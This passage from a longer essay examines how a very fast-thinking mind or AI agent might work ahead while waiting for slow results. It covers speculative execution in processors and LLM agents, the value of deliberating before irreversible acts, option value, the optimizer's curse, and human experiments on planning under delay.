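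Finally, trials can disturb one another. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some mixtures stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, which could have changed how much protein they made. The problem is worse when the trials involve people. If doctors vaccinate half a town, the other half also catches less disease, and the vaccine looks less effective than it is. If an agent tests a hundred prices on the same group of customers, their responses may mostly reflect having seen so many prices.

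## Working ahead while waiting for results or replies

However many trials a mind runs at once, it still has to wait for the results. Doctors know the problem well. When a patient has a serious infection, the laboratory may need two days to identify the bacterium from a blood sample. The doctor could use that time in three ways:

- Decide now which drug to give for each bacterium the laboratory might report. This is a contingency plan, which fixes in advance what to do for each result.
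- Start the drug for the likeliest bacterium today, and change it if the report names a different one. This is speculative execution, which means starting the next step on a guess about a result that has not arrived, and discarding the work if the guess was wrong.
- Give a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against most of the bacteria that could be responsible.

If the doctor only makes a contingency plan, the patient goes untreated for two days, and the doctor saves a few minutes of choosing a drug at the end. The other two responses start treatment at once. In serious cases a wrong guess could be fatal, so doctors usually give the broad-spectrum drug and switch to a narrower one when the report comes.

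### Preparing answers in advance

A contingency plan saves the time that would otherwise be spent thinking after the result arrives. Suppose a project has 20 sequential stages, each taking a week to run and eight hours of human thought to plan. Planning during the waits saves a person 160 hours, or nearly a week, but it saves a mind at s = 1,000 less than ten minutes over the 20 weeks.

Today's language models gain more than this by planning while they wait, because their thinking still takes noticeable time and money. In *IdleSpec* (2026), an agent drafts plans while a tool such as a web search runs. Some drafts assume the search will succeed, and others assume it will fail and propose a different approach. When the result arrives, the agent stops drafting and uses the plans as suggestions. On two sets of research questions, this raised the average accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from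 50.5 to 55.6 per cent. In 22 machine-learning competitions, it raised the number of medals from eight to ten, which could easily be luck.

*IdleSpec* also tested a small model that planned after each result arrived instead of during the wait. It answered 32.2 per cent of one set of questions correctly, against 31.8 per cent when it planned during the waits. Planning early halved the amount of text the model had to generate once results were in, so it saved time without improving the answers, though the time saved would be tiny for a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast.

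In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models a document or the first part of a problem before asking a question about it. One problem describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before it sees the question, a model can work out which stack sizes favour the second player (those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five). With this preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question to reach the same accuracy.

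Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict. On school mathematics and programming tasks, models that could think for a long time after the question did slightly better without it. Lin and colleagues suspect that the prepared notes contained distracting material.

A complete contingency plan also grows quickly with the number of stages it covers. If each of d stages has b possible results, there are b^d possible sequences of results. Ten results and five stages give 100,000 sequences. If each sequence takes an hour of human thought, a mind at s = 1,000 could plan for all of them in 100 hours, which is less than a week's wait. With six stages it would need 42 days. With ten results per stage, a thousandfold speed-up therefore lets the mind plan only three stages further ahead than a human could in the same time.

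Running all those stages would be much harder than planning them. No laboratory could run 100,000 versions of a project to cover every possibility, so a mind that wants to act before the results arrive usually has to guess.

### How a processor guesses

Computer processors have worked this way for decades. Programs contain branches, where the next instruction depends on some value: if an account balance is below zero, for example, the program charges a fee. Fetching the balance from main memory can take a few hundred ticks of the processor's clock. To avoid waiting, the processor does the following:

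1. It guesses which way the branch will go, mostly from how it went before.
2. It runs the instructions on that path, but keeps the results in temporary storage.
3. When the value arrives, it checks the guess. If the guess was right, it makes the results permanent, in the program's original order. If not, it discards them and takes the other path.

The guesses are usually right because programs repeat the same steps. An instruction at the end of a loop that runs 100 times sends the program back to the start of the loop 99 times. Wrong guesses use some electricity and cause a short delay, but they don't change the program's answer. However, in 2018, security researchers showed that attackers could recover passwords and other secrets from traces that discarded work had left in a processor's fast memory.

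### How far a chain of guesses can go

If the result of each stage in the 20-stage project determines how to run the next, the mind can start the first stage, guess its result, and start the second as if the guess were right. It then guesses the second result and continues in this way until d stages are running at once.

The first stage needs no guess, so it always counts. The second counts if one guess is right, which has probability p. The third needs two correct guesses, with probability p², and so on. The expected number of stages completed per round is therefore

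1 + p + p² + … + p^(d−1) = (1 − p^d)/(1 − p).

| Chance that each guess is right (p) | 2 stages launched | 5 launched | 10 launched | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 20 |

With p = 0.8 and five stages launched at once, the mind completes about 3.4 stages a week and discards a third of the work. The project takes roughly six weeks instead of 20, but the laboratory runs about 30 stages to complete 20. Launching ten at once would double the weekly work and add only 1.1 completed stages a week.

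Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 helps more, and extra thought may achieve this. The mind only needs to predict the result well enough to choose the right next step. If the same follow-up test is right for eight of ten equally likely results, choosing that test has a 0.8 chance of being right, while guessing the exact result has only a 0.1 chance. If the test is right for all ten, the mind can start it without guessing. Drafting a contingency plan is a good way to find such steps, even if the plan itself saves little time.

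The formula assumes that guesses are independent and that a later stage needs only information from the earlier ones, rather than something they make.

### What language model agents can guess

Language model agents wait for web pages, databases and test programs, and researchers have adapted the processor technique to these waits. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, distinguish three things an agent can guess. The last column applies their formulas to a mind that needs 29 seconds to think and then waits a day for each result, leaving out the time taken to guess:

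| Guess | What starts early | Most that a correct guess can save | Fast mind's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | The action, while the agent is still deciding on it | The thinking time or the wait, whichever is shorter | 29 seconds |
| The result of the current action | The agent's next thinking, during the wait | The thinking time or the wait, whichever is shorter | 29 seconds |
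| The result and the next action | The next action, during the wait | The thinking time plus the wait | 1 day and 29 seconds |

For an agent that thinks quickly, almost all of the gain from working ahead comes from starting the next physical step before the last result arrives. Predicting its own next action without starting it saves almost no time, because the agent would choose that action a moment later anyway.

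In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025) proved that their system, which guesses the next tool call while the main model is still writing, can at most double an agent's speed. It comes close to that limit only when writing and waiting for tool results take about the same time.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in recordings of agents doing programming tasks. When the model took 20 milliseconds to write each token, perfect guesses of the next action could have saved 43.3 per cent of the total time. At one millisecond per token, the possible saving fell to 25.7 per cent, because the tools had less thinking time to overlap with. Looking five actions ahead raised the possible saving at that speed to 65.2 per cent.

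### Hit rates and time saved

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that paired a slow model with a quick one, tested on chess games between language models. While one player thought about its move, the quick model guessed three likely moves, and the other player started working out a reply to each. At least one guess was right 54.7 per cent of the time, and the system saved 19.5 per cent of the playing time, on average over five runs.

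The system looks only one move ahead, which corresponds to launching two stages at once. With p = 0.547, the formula gives about 1.55 stages of progress per round, which would cut the total time by at most 35 per cent. The actual saving was smaller because guessing takes time and some positions need little analysis. Even perfect guesses would cut the time only by half unless the system looked further ahead.

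In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks further ahead. They named it after Robert Tomasulo, whose 1967 method lets processors run instructions out of order. One small model proposes the next action, a second predicts its result, and the first proposes the action after that. The system runs each proposed action in a private copy of the agent's files. It uses a result only if the main model later chooses the same action and the files that action read haven't changed since.

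About 42 per cent of the proposed actions passed these checks. On three sets of programming tasks, agents worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, and on the set with clear pass-or-fail results they solved the same share of tasks as before. Running actions early saved 30 per cent of the original time, while keeping thoughts that the agent had completed early saved only 10 per cent. The gains depended heavily on how much of a task's time went to running tools. A task that spent 74 per cent of its time in tools ran about twice as fast, while tasks that spent less than 15 per cent gained only 7 per cent on average.

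Long chains of correct guesses were rare. In Yu and colleagues' tests, no chain contributed more than four actions. Chen and colleagues found that a model predicted the next action correctly 20.9 per cent of the time, the next three 2.4 per cent, and the next five 1.2 per cent. If the guesses had been independent, the last two figures would have been 0.9 and 0.04 per cent, so some stretches of work must be much easier to predict than others. But the rates are still very low, and the table for chains of guesses shows that a mind with p = 0.2 gains almost nothing by launching more than two stages.

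Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by guessing a single slow action, such as a long test, that the agent will probably need at some point. Their system starts the action in an isolated copy of the files and keeps the result if the agent asks for that action before the files change. The agent can take other actions in between, as long as they don't change the files.

The system also chooses which results to guess by multiplying each one's probability by the time a correct guess would save. Weighting by time makes sense because 17 per cent of tool calls took up 97 per cent of the tool time. This method avoided 60.5 seconds of waiting per task, against 47.6 for picking the most likely results. The system saved 11.8 per cent of the total time when each token took 20 milliseconds to write, and 32.5 per cent when each took one millisecond. These figures come from replaying recorded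 tasks with calculated writing times, so live agents might save more or less.

Training and experience can improve the guesses. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, trained two small models to predict their own next tool call, which they did exactly 61.2 and 66.3 per cent of the time. This is easier than predicting several steps ahead, because the model already knows the latest result. When a model has to guess that result too, it predicts the next action correctly much less often. Li and colleagues gave such a model a memory of past tasks, which raised its rate of choosing the right next action from 12.7 to 19.9 per cent in customer service and from 20.5 to 27.5 per cent in searches of Wikipedia.

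Today's agents are also slowed by their own thinking. *ETA* (2026) reports that once a system hides the time spent waiting for tools, the reasoning after each result becomes the largest remaining source of delay. A mind that could think almost instantly would avoid this delay and could think far more about each guess, but nobody has measured how much that would raise the hit rates.

### Which steps are safe to start on a guess

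A processor can discard its mistakes because nothing outside it has acted on them. An agent that sends an email or deletes a record can't do that. Let V be the value of the time saved by a correct guess, C the cost of a wasted step, and L the cost of dealing with its effects. Starting early is worthwhile if

pV > (1 − p)(C + L).

With p = 0.8, V = 1,000 and C = 500, the left side is 800 and the right side is 100 if the step has no lasting effects. If repairing a mistake would add L = 5,000, the right side rises to 1,100 and the agent should wait. L can be so large for irreversible actions that even a very reliable guess may not justify them.

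Yu and colleagues therefore hold back network messages, final submissions and any command whose effects they can't trace. When they planted 20 hidden problems, such as a file that changed after an early test had read it, their system caught all of them. The system in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) checks less, accepting a whole prepared chain of actions if the first one matches the main model's next action. On one set of tasks this cut the running time by 44.9 per cent, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

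An agent has more freedom to work ahead when it can easily reverse its changes. Ye and colleagues had a quick model adjust a computer's scheduling settings every second, while a slower model took 10 to 15 seconds to make each decision and then overrode the quick model's setting. Together, the models found the best setting within 15 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200 seconds. The quick model alone settled on a worse setting.

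Physical things are usually harder to copy than software, but a biologist can split a cell culture and try the next treatment on half of it. A buyer can order parts from a supplier that allows free cancellation. A fast mind can put a lot of thought into finding versions of a step that it can undo, which may be more useful than a slightly better guess.

### Waiting for people

Ye and colleagues treat a person's reply as another slow call. In their simulated online shop, models guessed what a customer was about to ask and looked up the relevant information in advance. The models correctly predicted 22 to 38 per cent of the lookups. The quickest needed two or three seconds to guess, while a customer might take 30 seconds to type. A wrong lookup does the customer no harm, though issuing a refund on a guess might.

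Asking a person a question also takes up their time, which is just as valuable however fast the agent thinks. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a client wants a set of accounts in euros. Answering a question about it would take the client two minutes. If the agent doesn't ask and is wrong, the client loses 30 minutes finding the mistake, explaining it and reading a new version. The client therefore loses an average of three minutes if the agent doesn't ask, so it should ask. If it were more than about 93 per cent sure, asking would take more of the client's time than it saved on average.

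After asking, the agent can keep preparing the accounts in euros, and nine times out of ten they will be ready when the reply comes. Otherwise, it can discard them before the client sees them and start again with little effort.

The agent can also state its assumption, for example that the accounts will be in euros unless the client prefers dollars. If the note takes half a minute to read and the client replies only when the assumption is wrong, this takes 0.7 minutes on average. But silence may mean the client hasn't read the note. If clients overlook half of the notes, the average rises to nearly 1.9 minutes, hardly better than asking. Stating an assumption is reasonable for work that the agent can redo, but silence isn't sufficient permission to make a payment.

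Sending questions together takes less of the client's attention and shortens the wait. Suppose each message takes the client a minute to open and then get back to other work, plus a minute for every question in it, and replies take an hour. Eight questions, each sent after the last reply, take 16 minutes of the client's time and eight hours of waiting. Sent together, they take nine minutes and one hour. A human assistant might not discover the eighth question until days into the work. A fast mind can think through the whole job first, considering the answers it might get, and find most of the questions before sending any.

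The agent shouldn't send every question it finds, though. If each question has three possible answers and each answer leads to a different next question, a conversation of four questions becomes a list of 40. The client would need 41 minutes to answer the whole list, but only eight to answer the four relevant questions one at a time. The agent should send together the questions it will need answered regardless of the other answers, and guess the answers to the rest or postpone them.

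An agent waiting for a client's reply could prepare 20 versions of the accounts with little effort, one for each possible reply. It would do better to send only the version that fits once the reply arrives, so that the client doesn't have to read all 20.

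## How long to deliberate before an act that cannot be undone

A mind that works ahead can throw away a draft or cancel an order, but it can't put back a demolished building or make people forget a secret. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or only at a cost comparable with the stakes. A simple argument suggests that a fast mind would take such actions, and perhaps actions of every kind, seldom and with great care:

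1. Every act brings a long subjective wait. At s = 1,000, a part that arrives tomorrow is 2.7 years away.
2. Mistakes are costly to repair, because a repair takes further acts, each with its own wait.
3. Thought costs little, so the mind can afford to check each act thoroughly beforehand.

### Waits, repairs and the price of checking

Each round of feedback involves one wait, however many acts it includes. Long waits are therefore a reason to have few rounds, though each round may include many acts. The mind can also pause until the result arrives, losing only the wall-clock time that a person would lose.

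How long a mistake takes to repair depends mostly on what went wrong. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, while a collapsed bridge takes years to replace however fast the engineers think. Faster thinking does shorten the time needed to prevent a mistake. At s = 1,000, an extra subjective hour of checking delays the work by 3.6 seconds.

How much checking does that justify? Suppose an act loses 10,000 if it goes wrong, and each hour of wall-clock delay costs 10. At the start the risk of failure is 35 per cent. Of this, 30 points come from errors that the mind could find by thinking, and every ten hours of human thought halves them. The other 5 points come from facts that nobody has observed yet. After h hours of human thought, the expected loss is

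10,000 × (0.05 + 0.30 × 2^(−h/10)) + 10h/s.

The mind should stop when another hour of thought would cost more in delay than it saves in expected losses:

| | Human | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best amount of thought (human hours) | 44 | 143 | 243 |
| Wall-clock time taken | 44 hours | 9 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| Remaining risk | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The fast mind is more careful, as the argument predicts, but an onlooker would hardly call it hesitant, because it acts after nine minutes where a person would take 44 hours. Its acts are rare only when counted per hour of thought. The extra care lowers the risk by less than 1.5 points, because thinking can't reduce the remaining 5 points. To reduce those, the mind has to wait for new information or go and get it.

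### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting by asking when a government should develop wild land. Development is permanent, while land left alone can still be developed later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investments in a 1994 book. Siddiqui's lecture slides, *TIØ 1*, give their standard example.

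A firm can build a factory for 1,600 but could not resell it. The factory would earn 200 this year and then either 300 or 100 every year after that, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

- Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600.
- Waiting a year, and building only if earnings rise, is worth ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) = 773.

Building now would make money on average, but waiting is worth 173 more. By waiting, the firm gives up the first year's earnings but avoids owning a factory that never pays back its cost.

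If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, it would build next year with the same prospects, which is worth 600/1.1, or 545, today. The delay therefore loses 55 and the news gains 227, which leaves the net gain of 173. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and business versions of option value are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, disagrees because the environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who waits (227 here), while the business version measures the net gain from waiting (173). Traeger is right, but this doesn't undermine Fisher's main point that the option to postpone is valuable because the decision maker learns in the meantime. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this kind of value likewise requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an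 opportunity to learn.

A faster mind doesn't get next year's earnings figures any sooner. At s = 1,000 it could do a thousand years of thinking about the factory during the wait, and the only part that would help with the timing is whatever lets it predict those figures. The prediction would have to be good. Building now beats waiting only if the chance of a rise is above 88 per cent, so the mind would have to reason its way there from 50. Even a method certain to reveal the answer today would be worth only 800 in total, or 27 more than simply waiting. (This is the value of computation again, measured against a good alternative.)

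The case for waiting depends as much on irreversibility as on the news. If the firm could sell the factory next year for the full 1,600, building now would be worth 827, more than waiting. The two choices would be worth the same at a resale price of 1,480. An agent that can recover nearly all of what it puts in should usually act and see what happens.

Thinking about the wrong outcomes can also waste the time. Ben Bernanke showed in 1983 that only the severity of the bad case affects whether it is better to wait. Raising earnings in the good case from 300 to 400 would add 500 to the value of both building now and waiting, so waiting would still be ahead by 173. But raising earnings in the bad case from 100 to 150 would make building now the better choice, worth 850 against 795 for waiting. A mind deciding whether to postpone an irreversible act should therefore put most of its thought into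 what could go wrong.

### News that comes only from acting

The firm learns next year's earnings by waiting, but nobody will know how much an unfamiliar kind of factory costs to build until somebody starts building one. Siddiqui notes that in such cases it may be better to invest in a first phase just to learn the cost.

Small first steps can be worthwhile even when they look inefficient. In another of Siddiqui's examples, a power company needs 100 megawatts of new capacity this year and another 100 next year. It can build one large coal plant or two small oil plants. If oil prices stay steady, coal is cheaper, at 579 million dollars against 611 million, including all future running costs. But if the cost of running on oil will either rise by half or fall by half next year, it is cheaper to start with one small oil plant. The company can then choose the cheaper fuel for the rest later, which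 brings the expected cost down to 555 million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when land can be developed gradually.

### The optimizer's curse

A mind that can do a lot of thinking before it acts may compare a huge number of plans and pick the one it estimates to be best. Every estimate contains some error, and a plan is more likely to be picked if its value is overestimated. The chosen plan will therefore tend to turn out worse than expected, even if the mind's estimates are not too optimistic in general. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

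Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen plan's value is not underestimated on average. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best plan's, which is zero on average.

The size of the curse depends on how many plans the mind compares. Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that the errors are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation (typical size) of σ. The average overestimate is then σ times the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, for which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several formulas. The last column assumes that every plan is really worth 100 and that σ is 20:

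| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner | What the winner seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 131 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 197 |

This does no harm if the mind is only choosing among the plans, since they are all equally good. But suppose carrying out any of them would destroy something worth 120. A mind that considers one plan will usually leave that thing alone, while a mind that considers a thousand will almost always find one that it mistakenly judges to be well worth the sacrifice.

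The curse is weaker when some plans really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, give figures for three plans. With equal true values, the average overestimate is 0.85σ. It falls to 0.54σ if the true values are one σ apart and 0.21σ if they are two apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, because of an error in the simulation.)

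The optimizer's curse is worse when the mind knows much more about some plans than others. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described a game with ten boxes of coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest was 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label got five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box held. A wide search could have the same effect, because it turns up strange plans along with familiar ones, and the estimates for strange plans are usually the least reliable.

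### Why more checking may not help

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for plans of its kind. If such plans have an average value of m, and their true values vary around it with standard deviation T, the corrected estimate (assuming bell-shaped distributions) is

m + (estimate − m) × T²/(T² + σ²).

With m = 100, T = 10 and σ = 20, a plan that seems worth 165 is worth about 113 on average, so the mind in the example would keep the thing worth 120.

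This works if the mind knows σ. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from, which is a serious question for a fast mind. More thought reduces errors from hasty calculation, but it won't reveal a false assumption in the model if it only repeats the calculation. A mind that has checked its figures a thousand times might well conclude that σ is only 5. The formula would then give 152 instead of 113, and the mind would go ahead.

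The curse is weaker when every plan shares the same assumption, because an error in it gives no plan an advantage. If all the plans for an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together. Comparing the plans, however many there are, won't reveal the error.

In the comments on the blog post, one person hoped that a superintelligence would have less trouble with this than people do. Another expected the trouble to be about as serious, because the world will always be more complex than any mind's model of it. The second view seems more plausible when the trouble comes from errors in the model.

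A small real test brings in new facts. Suppose the mind picks the plan that seems to be worth 165 and runs a pilot that is no more accurate than the original estimate. The pilot will give a value of 100 on average, because the mind chose the plan before the pilot's errors existed and so could not have selected for favourable ones. One mediocre measurement can therefore remove a bias that more searching would have increased. The mind should pilot only one plan or a few, though, because piloting all thousand and choosing the highest result would bring the bias back.

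A pilot can miss problems that appear only at full scale. For example, a bridge that is safe with ten people on it may sway with a thousand. Some acts, such as launching a space probe, cannot be tried on a small scale. But where a pilot is easy to run, a fast mind has more reason than a person to run one before a large act. It will probably have searched through far more plans to find its favourite, so it is more likely to have overrated the one it chose.

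### When delay is the bigger risk

In the example so far, waiting costs the firm only some earnings and interest. *Chapter 22*, a set of lecture notes on investment options, adds the sales lost to competitors who act now. Suppose that a rival may build first and take the whole market if the firm waits, but that building now would keep the rival out. Waiting is worth 773 if no rival comes and nothing if one does, so it is the worse choice if the chance of a rival is above 22 per cent. The same calculation applies to any opportunity that might disappear, such as a site that someone else may buy.

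In most markets, competition would push fast minds to cut back on testing more than on thinking. Skipping nine minutes of thought gains almost nothing against a rival, while skipping a month-long pilot or a year of waiting could win the market. The danger is that each competitor then acts after much reasoning but with very little evidence. Trading races are an exception, because microseconds can matter there and even thinking takes too long.

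Delay can also be dangerous in itself. Sandberg distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a situation does, from transition risks, which come from changing it. Take a town below an old dam that has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. Replacing the dam carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and each year spent recording how the ground moves halves that figure. Adding the two risks gives:

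| Years of recording before replacement | Risk while waiting | Risk of replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.25% | 7.25% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.3% | 10.3% |

The town should wait about two years. Faster engineers wouldn't shorten the wait, because they can't speed up the ground's movement. If a year's worth of calculation could replace a year of records, a mind at s = 1,000 would do nearly twelve years' worth in just over four days, and the total risk would fall to about one in 3,800.

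Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as with the dam. If it bursts during the study, it is too late to replace it. An agent that treats every action as permanent and every delay as harmless would badly misjudge this case.

### Where few, careful acts make sense

A fast mind choosing where to bury nuclear waste, for example, would be sensible to think for a very long time by its own measure and then act once. Moving the waste afterwards would be extremely expensive. Geologists already have a lot of data for the mind to work through, but a pilot project lasting a few years can't show how the rock will behave over thousands of years. The waste can stay in surface containers for decades at a modest cost while the mind deliberates.

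The advice changes if any of these features is missing. If the act is easy to reverse, the mind should try things freely, and try many at once if results are slow. If the missing facts will arrive by themselves, it should wait about as long as a person would, unless it can predict them. If they come only from trying, it should start with a small test. If the danger grows while it waits, it should think for as long as thinking takes almost no wall-clock time, then act on what it knows.

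## What people do when results come slowly

If slow or expensive actions call for more planning, people should plan more when acting becomes slower. Psychologists have tested this with puzzles by making each move a little harder.

### Puzzles with expensive moves

In the eight-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three tray, and the solver slides them into the one empty square until they are in order. When a move takes a single keystroke, people tend to try moves and see what happens. In experiments that the psychologists Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne published in 1998, people who had to type several keystrokes per move planned more and made fewer moves.

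O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested two other obstacles. In the eight-puzzle, people had to wait after each move before making another. In a second puzzle, where pieces slide into a gap or jump over a neighbour, only undoing a move was made harder. Both changes shifted effort from moving to planning. The second result suggests that people plan more when mistakes are harder to repair, even if the moves stay easy.

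This is what we'd expect from someone trying to save time. Suppose a person can solve a puzzle in 40 moves without planning, or in 20 moves after a minute of planning. If a move takes one second, planning makes the job slower, at 80 seconds against 40. If a move takes five seconds, planning makes it faster, at 160 seconds against 200. The two methods take the same time at three seconds a move. A mind at s = 1,000 would finish the same planning in 0.06 seconds, so planning would save it time whenever a move took more than 0.003 seconds.

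Slow access to information has a similar effect. Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011), in *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, asked 36 people to rearrange blocks to match a target pattern. Those who had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds each time they wanted to see the target did more of their planning before they started moving blocks. At s = 1,000, that wait would last 42 subjective minutes.

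However, the rules of these puzzles are fixed and the solver knows them all, so planning can replace almost any trial move. The experiments show that people think more when acting takes more time or effort, but they don't show that thinking would help as much if people were missing facts about the world.

### A forced pause

Around 1970, researchers at the RAND Corporation tried a harder problem, which Boehm (1970), in *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology*, describes. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, had two hours to place three emergency hospitals on a map and write rules for when ambulances should use the motorways. They had to make the average response time as short as possible, with no emergency more than 12 minutes away. A computer scored each proposal, and then some people had to wait before they could submit another. The five groups had:

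- no forced pause
- a pause of five minutes
- a pause of eight minutes
- a pause that varied but averaged five minutes
- no forced pause, but a request to stay off the computer as much as possible.

The five-minute group found the best solutions on average and spent less of their own time finding them. People with free access used the computer about twice as much as those with forced pauses. The group that held back voluntarily made half as many proposals as the free-access group and did almost as well. Even people who did well with a pause disliked it.

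*A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) found that people who had to wait eight minutes between proposals did worse than those who waited five, and that the longer wait disrupted experienced users in particular. The longer wait also limited people to about 15 proposals in two hours, compared with 24 for the shorter one, so they may have done worse because they had too few trials rather than too much time to think.

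Each group had only about four people, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact lengths. Still, the benefit of the five-minute pause seems odd at first, because the free-access group could also have stopped to think for five minutes. Seven and colleagues found evidence that some users felt pressure to submit their next proposal too soon. People apparently don't always find the best mix of thinking and trying on their own, and a mind with far more time to think might not either.

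### Waiting without the result

During RAND's pauses, people could study the score of their last proposal, but someone waiting for an experiment doesn't have the result yet. *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving* (Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues, 1969) studied this second kind of delay at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, using a computer that held back each result for 1 to 100 seconds. The four researchers were also the only participants.

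They measured how long each task took, not counting the waits. If people think during the waits, this working time should fall as the waits get longer.

| Task | Working time with longer delays | Results requested with longer delays |
|---|---|---|
| Bend a line until it fits between two curves | Fell | Fell slightly |
| Work out which operations turned two inputs into an output | Rose | No clear change |
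| Solve varied scientific problems, each about ten minutes long without delays | Rose | Highest at 10 seconds, for no obvious reason |

In the first task, the participants planned their next adjustment during the wait and often typed it in. In the other two, they needed more working time when the waits were longer, even though they had more time to think. Morfield and colleagues suggest that long delays are distracting. Forgetting probably also contributes, because a person in the middle of a complicated calculation has to remember several partial results and may have forgotten some of them after 100 seconds. More careful planning could also have added to the working time, but in the second task it didn't clearly reduce the number of results the participants needed.

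People also get tired and bored during longer delays. A software mind that saves its state needn't lose its place, so long waits may not harm it as they harmed people in these experiments. It should still get the benefit seen in the first task, as long as it can prepare a useful next step without knowing the result.

### Programmers who waited for the computer

In the 1960s, many programmers waited hours for every result. They handed in a program, the computer centre ran it in a batch with other people's, and they got a printout back. When interactive terminals arrived, critics said instant access would make programmers lazy and careless.

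Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, tested this with 12 experienced programmers. Each wrote and debugged two programs, one that solved algebraic equations and one that found the way through a maze. They debugged one of the programs at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for every run. The averages were:

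| | Terminal | Two-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: hours of debugging | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Maze: hours of debugging | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Algebra: seconds of computer time | 1,266 | 907 |
| Maze: seconds of computer time | 229 | 191 |

Programmers took much less time to debug at the terminal, but the hours recorded without it include the waits for results. Lampson objected in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that the experimenters hadn't considered what their numbers meant. Without the terminal, programmers took 15.7 hours longer on the algebra program, equal to about eight waits, and 8.3 hours longer on the maze program, equal to about four. If they submitted more runs than that, they spent less time working than they did at the terminal. They also used 28 per cent less computer time on the algebra program and 17 per cent less on the maze program. This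 would make sense if they checked their programs more carefully before each run, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The programmers also differed widely. The fastest debugged the algebra program in 6 hours and the slowest in 170, a ratio of 28 to 1 that became famous. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, points out that this ratio mixes people who used the terminal with people who waited for results. Within a single condition the largest ratio was 14 to 1, or 9.5 to 1 without the three people who wrote in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's instructions. Using data from dozens of software experiments, Prechelt estimates that the typical difference between slower and faster programmers is about 2 to 1.

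With only six people in each group, one person can decide the comparison. The averages and spreads that Sackman and colleagues report imply that the programmer who took 170 hours was in the group that waited. Without that person, the group's average for the algebra program falls from 50 hours to about 26, which is less than the average at the terminal. The maze result depends less on one person. Without the slowest programmer, who took 26 hours, the group that waited still averaged nearly 10 hours, against 4 at the terminal.

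A second experiment gave nine trainees easier problems. In one condition they had to log off after every run and queue for a terminal, usually for a matter of minutes. This time those who waited used more computer time, and they spent far more extra hours debugging than the wait could explain.

The journal version, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), offers an explanation for each result. The trainees may have had to "warm up" after every interruption by recalling the details of the problem. The experienced programmers may have deliberately used more computer time at the terminal, trying things out to save themselves the effort of thinking. Sackman and colleagues couldn't tell whether either explanation was right. If the second is right, a fast mind should think more and run fewer trials, because it can think faster than it can run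 a trial.

### Driving on Mars

A programmer can fix a failed program and run it again, but nobody can go to Mars to free a stuck rover, so operators try to rehearse before the rover moves. In 2009 the rover Spirit got stuck in soft ground. Engineers spent months rehearsing ways to free it with a test rover in a sandbox on Earth, but Spirit never got out.

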